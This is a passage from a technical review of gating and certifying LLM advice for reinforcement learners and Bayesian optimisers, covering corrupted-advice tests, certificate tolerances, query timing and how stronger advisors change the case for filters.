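In the survey study, only real results could correct the learner once it had trained on the LLM's answers. A gate can instead reject bad advice before it does damage. To test this in BabyAI, the researchers replaced half of the advisor's valid answers with plausible wrong moves. The execution certificate, which checks each answer against the learner's intervals, accepted about 47% of the wrong moves and 65% of the right ones. Without the certificate, the system carried out all the wrong moves.

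Switching off the certificate raised the return by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal, even though half of the advice was wrong. The certificate had blocked about a third of the right moves, which lowered the return more than blocking wrong moves raised it.

The researchers then tried tighter and looser tolerances on GoToObj, again with half of the answers corrupted. At a tolerance of 0.05, no advice could pass and the system stopped asking for it. The certificate accepted none of the wrong moves at 0.1, 47% at 0.25 and 72% at 0.5. No tolerance raised the return by a statistically reliable amount. A tolerance of 0.25 is larger than the average return on either task, so even a perfect test at that setting would let many poor moves through.

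The certificate's guarantee assumes that the learner's intervals contain the true values. In BabyAI, the intervals came from the disagreement among several neural-network estimates, which doesn't ensure that they do. The certificate may work better against an advisor that keeps making the same mistake. In a simpler problem with a simulated advisor of that kind, it reduced the rate at which the system followed wrong advice from 0.88 to 0.23, but the return barely changed, from 0.361 to 0.368.

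Chang and colleagues replaced the LLM with random suggestions on three test functions with six to eight settings. LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained continued to improve and generally beat random search, while LLINBO-Justify progressed more cautiously. This is a mild test because random suggestions spread across the search space and are sometimes useful, whereas a misleading advisor could keep directing the search to the same bad region.

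Giroux and colleagues ran that harder test on their 40 tuning tasks by telling every system that the worst settings were the best. HAPBO fell behind at first, then recovered better than every other system that used the advice except BORA. They acknowledge that HAPBO can still do worse than ordinary optimisation when the belief is misleading and the search is short.

HAPBO also gave its advisor little trust in most of these trials. Its rule assigned a trust level of 0.325 to a typical belief that came only from the LLM, so a setting that the LLM rated as worthless kept 67.5% of its usual score. At the maximum trust of 0.9, it would have kept only 10%, and recovery would probably have taken longer.

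LIBRA's published tests don't include the kind of advisor that defeats its gate, one that always recommends the same inferior treatment, like the advisor in the clinic. In their synthetic tests, Cao and colleagues simulated an LLM that recommends the best treatment with a set probability, 80% in the main test, and a random one otherwise. The random recommendations send some patients to every treatment, so all the intervals narrow and the learner eventually takes over. The tests therefore give no reason to trust LIBRA with an advisor like the clinic's.

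### Whether the gates asked at the right moments

A gate can beat the learner alone even if it times its calls poorly, because advice might help at almost any time. The BabyAI study checked for this by giving two simpler rules the same number of calls as the calibrated gate. One rule asked at random steps, and the other used its calls as early as possible. The table shows how much higher the gate's return was than theirs.

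| Task and advisor | Compared with random moments | Compared with asking early |
|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5 billion parameters | +0.019 ± 0.018 | +0.010 ± 0.018 |
| GoToObj, 7 billion parameters | +0.003 ± 0.017 | +0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5 billion parameters | −0.014 ± 0.023 | +0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal, 7 billion parameters | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

The gate was reliably better in only one of the eight comparisons, against asking at random moments with the smaller advisor. It never clearly beat asking early. In another set of runs, asking early also beat the learner alone on GoToObj, by 0.024 ± 0.017. The gain in BabyAI therefore seems to come mostly from using a modest amount of advice, and the gate's choice of when to ask added little that the trial could detect.

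The benefit also shrank as the learner improved. When the researchers extended the GoToObj runs to 500 episodes, the gate's advantage over the learner alone fell to 0.016 ± 0.022. The longer runs used a slower exploration schedule, so they are not a direct continuation of the shorter ones.

The gate made fewer calls when the penalty per call was higher. On GoToObj, it made 4.2 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.6 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05. But it could not detect when a whole task offered little to gain. On a task called Pickup, it made 224 calls to the smaller advisor in a run, although the return was only about 0.01 with or without advice.

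Errors in the gate's own estimates may explain part of this. The researchers set the gate's margin for error to cover the estimation error in 90% of cases, but among the cases where asking appeared to have some value, it covered the error in only 47%. In most of the cases used to set the margin, the advisor named the move the learner would have made anyway, so there was no error and the margin came out too small.

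Setting a separate margin for the cases where asking appeared valuable raised coverage to 85%, but coverage in the worst subgroups was still only 30% to 43%, and the return did not measurably change. The gate did place its calls well in the combination-lock problem described earlier, where the researchers could calculate each query's true value.

The other trials provide less evidence about timing. LIBRA called the language model often at first and then rarely, but Cao and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed schedule with the same number of calls. LLINBO-Transient uses a fixed schedule and never evaluates the advice, yet it did well in the simulations and on the printer. It was also faster than the gates that check each suggestion. On one test function, a run took 93 seconds, compared with 167 for Justify and 197 for Constrained. HAPBO asks only once, at the start, so it does not have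 to decide when to ask again.

A designer should therefore compare any new gate with a fixed schedule that uses the same number of calls early in the run. If the gate can't beat the schedule, the schedule is the better choice because it is simpler, as long as its few early decisions can't do serious harm.

### What a stronger advisor changes

Many of these results come from advisors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two small Qwen2.5 models, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The runs were short, at 500 simulated patients, 60 BabyAI episodes or a few dozen optimisation trials. In runs this short, a guarantee about how regret grows matters little in practice, and a learner has little time to overtake a good advisor.

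In trials that compared advisors, the stronger ones helped by varying amounts. Cao and colleagues found lower regret with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5 Turbo, though its decisions were not optimal. Giroux and colleagues found that more capable LLMs, including commercial frontier models, described the good settings more accurately, but the searches improved only modestly. In BabyAI, the larger Qwen model was hardly better than the smaller one.

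A newer version of a model can be a worse advisor for a particular task. Bayley and colleagues had collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months before their main experiments, and those older answers reduced regret more on all three surveys than answers from the later version. A test of an advisor can therefore go out of date when its developer changes the model.

A better advisor reduces the need for a fallback when only average results matter. In the clinic, an advisor that is wrong for 0.3% of patients loses 6 recoveries over 10,000 patients, while the learner alone typically loses 62.

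An imprecise filter also becomes harder to justify as the advisor improves. Suppose a certificate accepts 65% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, as in BabyAI. If half of the advice is wrong, the certificate blocks about two right answers for every three wrong ones. If 5% is wrong, it blocks more than 12 right answers for every wrong one, and at 0.5% it blocks about 130. These acceptance rates may not hold for other advisors, but any filter with a fixed error rate has the same problem. A system with a strong advisor needs a more accurate filter, or one that it applies only where a mistake would be serious.

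The remaining errors are also harder to find. Auditing 100 random cases will almost certainly reveal a mistake if the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, but there is a 90% chance that it will reveal none if the advisor is wrong 0.1% of the time. Asking the model again may not help, because the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested made about as many repeated errors as smaller ones.

Rare errors can still matter when the harm is permanent. In the chemical plant described earlier, an advisor that mistakenly recommended the faster setting for 0.3% of batches would have about a 3% chance of destroying the reactor over 10,000 batches. The advisor's record would probably give no warning, because about 97% of runs of that length would end without an explosion.
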